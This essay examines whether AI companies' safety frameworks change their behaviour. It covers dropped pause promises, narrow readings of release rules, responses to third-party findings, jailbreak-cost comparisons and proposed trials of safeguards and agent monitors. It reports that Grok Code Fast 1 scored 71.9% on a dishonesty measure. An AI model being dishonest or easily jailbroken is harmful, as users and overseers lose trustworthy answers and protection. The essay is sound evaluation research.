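In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier policy's promise to pause development if it could not meet the safety requirements for a model. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, on why it changed. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

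In this case, the official explanation includes a commercial motive. There is also a safety argument against a careful company pausing alone, since less careful ones may then take the lead. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate promises that reduced returns.

Legal risk is a less convincing motive for deleting strict promises, although the fines in California's SB 53 do give companies a reason to delete them. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it, which Gallagher describes as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached. The promise to pause was in the voluntary policy, where it carried less legal risk. Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal compliance, while its Preparedness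 Framework sets out the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

Someone could check whether dropping the promise has made a difference so far by applying the old policy's thresholds to every model Anthropic has released since February and seeing whether any would have been stopped. But as Karnofsky describes, when failing a test would mean a very expensive pause, the people who run the test have a reason to find that the model passed. A binding commitment can therefore distort the test results without changing the decision.

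In the two best-known acts of restraint in 2026, Anthropic in April and OpenAI in September apparently went further than their written policies required. The strictest written promise didn't last. Frameworks can still be useful, because a company can shelve a model for failing a test only if it runs the test, and frameworks probably help safety teams get the staff and authority to run tests.

### Three rules that did not stop a release

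Gallagher works for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks when companies change or violate their safety policies. Her examples are therefore mostly failures, and nobody keeps a list of releases that a framework quietly delayed. But three of her cases show what can happen when a rule applies, or seems to, and the company wants to release the model anyway.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for hacking. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its safeguards against misalignment might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no reliable way to test. The framework gives this argument only limited support. It requires these safeguards for any model rated High for hacking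 that OpenAI uses internally on a large scale, and autonomy comes up only in the accompanying description of the risk.

The same month, Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". Google said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that it had done further tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along.

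xAI's case is the clearest because its rule was numerical. The general-purpose Grok models all scored below the company's 50% limit on dishonesty, but Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI released a week after publishing the limit, scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that agents doing real work on a computer arguably pose a greater risk of loss of control. She is probably right about that, and in any case a limit is worth little if the company can decide after the test which models it covers.

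### How companies respond to outside findings

A few famous cases can't show how companies usually behave. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

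The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse if they were empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). A response counted only if the company documented a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

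That leaves 25 findings, or 14%, with a documented response, but the true share is probably higher. If companies had quietly fixed another 70 of the problems, they would have responded to 95 of the 179, or 53%, and the public record would look the same. Companies can have good reason to stay silent, because announcing that they have closed a loophole may lead attackers to similar ones. They may also not want to credit a critic. The 14% could also include some overcounting, since a company might credit an outsider for a change it was already planning.

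A documented response shows that a company acted, but someone has to repeat the original test to find out whether the remedy works. Governments did not put much pressure on companies either. The study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy, and only one of those led to binding government action.

The Belfer Center compares this with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. A deadline would make the numbers much easier to interpret. If companies had 90 days to answer each serious finding, confidentially where necessary, a regulator could publish the share of findings they fixed without revealing the fixes themselves.

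### Framework grades beside jailbreak results

The other approach is to check whether companies with better scores for their promises also have better safeguards. FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies in July 2026, just after the Future of Life Institute graded the same companies' safety frameworks. Three of the four also have scores for the White House commitments. The fourth, xAI, has none because it never signed them.

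| Company and model | Framework grade | White House score | Average cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | B- | 83% | more than about $14,200 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | C+ | 83% | more than about $14,200 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C | about 80% | $278 |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | D | none | $58 |

The White House scores are a poor guide to these results. Google scored only a few points below OpenAI and Anthropic, yet its model was at least 50 times cheaper to break than theirs. This isn't surprising, because only three of the 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues used concern red-teaming: whether a company does it internally, whether outsiders do it, and which risks it covers. None of the three depends on what the red-teaming finds, and the scores are older than any of these models.

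The framework grades look much better, because the two companies with the highest grades are the two whose safeguards held. But there are only six ways to choose two companies out of four:

4! ÷ (2! × 2!) = 6

If the grades were unrelated to the results, there would still be a 1 in 6 chance (about 17%) that the two best-graded companies were the two that held. The order of the other two companies also matches, and the chance of both matches occurring by luck is 1 in 12 (about 8%). Neither figure meets the usual 5% standard. With six companies, three of which held, a perfect match would occur by luck 1 time in 20, and with eight companies split evenly, 1 time in 70.

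Trying several scorecards also makes a chance match more likely. If three unrelated scorecards each had a one in six chance of picking the right pair, at least one would do so 42% of the time. Real scorecards overlap, so the chance is lower, but a match found by searching is still weaker evidence. The Institute's graders may also have known which companies had a reputation for strong safeguards when they graded the frameworks, which would make the grades agree with the results more than they should.

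Gray Swan's cheating test ranks the flagship models similarly, with OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Google, and xAI far behind. This makes it more likely that the gap between the companies is real. But the test covers no additional companies, so it adds no new evidence that promises caused the gap.

### Why good promises and good results might go together

A large safety budget can pay for lawyers and researchers to write a detailed framework and for engineers to build filters. If Anthropic spends more than xAI on both, its framework and safeguards could both be better even if the framework had no effect on the safeguards. Company culture could also improve both, because employees who worry about catastrophes tend to ask for strict policies and work harder on safeguards.

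Capability is a third possible explanation. A company whose models are more dangerous has more reason to write a careful policy and to guard those models well. A more capable model might also be better at recognizing a disguised harmful request. But general ability explained little of the variation in resistance to attack in AISI's tests, so this part of the explanation is probably weaker than budget or culture.

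Comparisons within one company avoid much of this problem, since the budget and culture are the same. For example, AISI's experts found one model's safeguards much harder to break for biological misuse, which the frameworks single out, than for other harms. This is consistent with companies working harder on a risk because their frameworks name it. But companies probably named biological weapons because they feared them most, and they might have guarded against them most carefully anyway.

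xAI's models show how results can diverge under the same promise. Its 2025 limit on answering restricted questions covered both biology and chemistry. Yet when Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3, the newer model had improved only in biology. Whatever led xAI to fix biology first, it wasn't the wording of that limit.

### Testing before and after a policy changes

A stronger design is to run the same test before and after a company changes its policy, and to run it at a second company that made no change. Suppose the first company promises to screen every answer for weapons help. The share of attacks that succeed against its model falls from 40% to 15%, while at the second company it falls from 40% to 30%, perhaps because the whole industry learned to block some old tricks. The estimated effect is then

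(40 − 15) − (40 − 30) = 15 percentage points

Economists call this difference-in-differences. It works only if both companies would have improved by the same amount without the promise. Researchers can check that assumption by testing several older versions from each company to see whether the two companies' results were changing at the same rate.

FAR.AI's tests of older and newer models come closest to testing whether commitments changed results. But FAR.AI did not design them to measure the effect of a policy change, and each new Grok or Claude differs from the last in many ways besides its safeguards. A company could isolate the effect of new filters by keeping its old ones and running them on the new model too. Testers would need archived models and filters, the date of each change, and attacks that none of the developers had seen.

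Testing might not need experts in every round. Across the ten combinations of model and domain that Timm and colleagues tested for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a correlation of 0.93, so cheap random attacks exposed much the same weak spots. This may not hold for the strongest models, where neither kind of attack found a universal jailbreak.

The ethical problems with this design are fairly small, because no real user has to go without protection. However, testers produce dangerous answers and working attacks, which they have to store securely and leave out of their publications. The old models also need protection from theft.

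### Introducing a safeguard in stages

Companies often can't introduce a safeguard everywhere at once, which allows a better comparison. Suppose a company divides its business customers into four groups and switches on a new monitor for one more group every two weeks, in random order. In week three, two groups have the monitor and two don't. If a new jailbreak spreads online that week, it affects all four groups, so it doesn't distort the comparison.

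The random order is essential. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 customer by customer at the US government's request, but security concerns determined who got access, so researchers could not treat early and late customers as equivalent groups. That release also staggered access to the model, whereas this design gives everyone the same model and staggers the safeguard.

The company would need weekly misuse figures from audits independent of the new monitor, because the monitor would raise the protected groups' counts just by detecting more misuse. The ethical objection is that some customers get protection later than others. The delay is easy to defend if the company lacks the capacity to protect everyone immediately, but much harder to defend if it holds back a finished safeguard just to improve the statistics.

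### Switching a safeguard on at random

A randomized trial gives the strongest evidence. A company could randomly assign half of its accounts to an extra safeguard and keep only the existing ones for the rest. Spending, culture and capability would be the same for both groups, so any difference beyond chance would come from the extra safeguard. The company should randomize accounts rather than messages, because otherwise a user could resend a blocked request until it was assigned to the group without the extra safeguard.

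As in the earlier calculation for yearly incidents, detecting a halving of serious misuse takes enough conversations in each group to produce about 37 cases at the old rate:

| Serious misuse without the extra safeguard | Conversations to audit in each group |
|---|---|
| 200 per million | 185,000 |
| 1 per million | 37 million |

If a few accounts are responsible for most of the misuse, the trial needs more users. Users in the two groups may also share jailbreaks. Because some misuse would move elsewhere, the trial would overstate how much the safeguard reduces misuse overall.

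Medical researchers generally consider a randomized trial ethical only if experts are unsure which treatment is better. By that standard, no AI company should turn off its filter for nerve-agent requests for half its users. It could compare two strong filters, or test whether a second filter adds anything to the first. For the worst kinds of misuse, it could randomly assign the safeguards to hired attackers instead of real users. A fair trial would also count the legitimate questions that the extra filter blocks.

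Monitors for AI agents are a good candidate for such a trial. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. That gives the company a reason to find out which parts work. It could randomly assign the monitors that use the most computing to research runs in properly sealed environments, where a failure would not reach anyone outside. Publishing the results would help only if others could trust them, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' safety claims. An independent auditor could make the random assignments and keep the records.

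Even a perfect trial would not show that the company built the safeguard because of its commitment. The evidence for that is in its internal records. OpenAI, for example, could publish how many releases its internal safety group reviewed each year, how often the group advised a delay, and how often leaders overruled it. One shelved model would be much stronger evidence of strict standards if the group had reviewed five releases that year than if it had reviewed fifty.

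Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that a company publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what it did differently because of it. The report would be more convincing if the company had written down its plans, including each model's intended launch date and safeguards, before anyone saw the test results.
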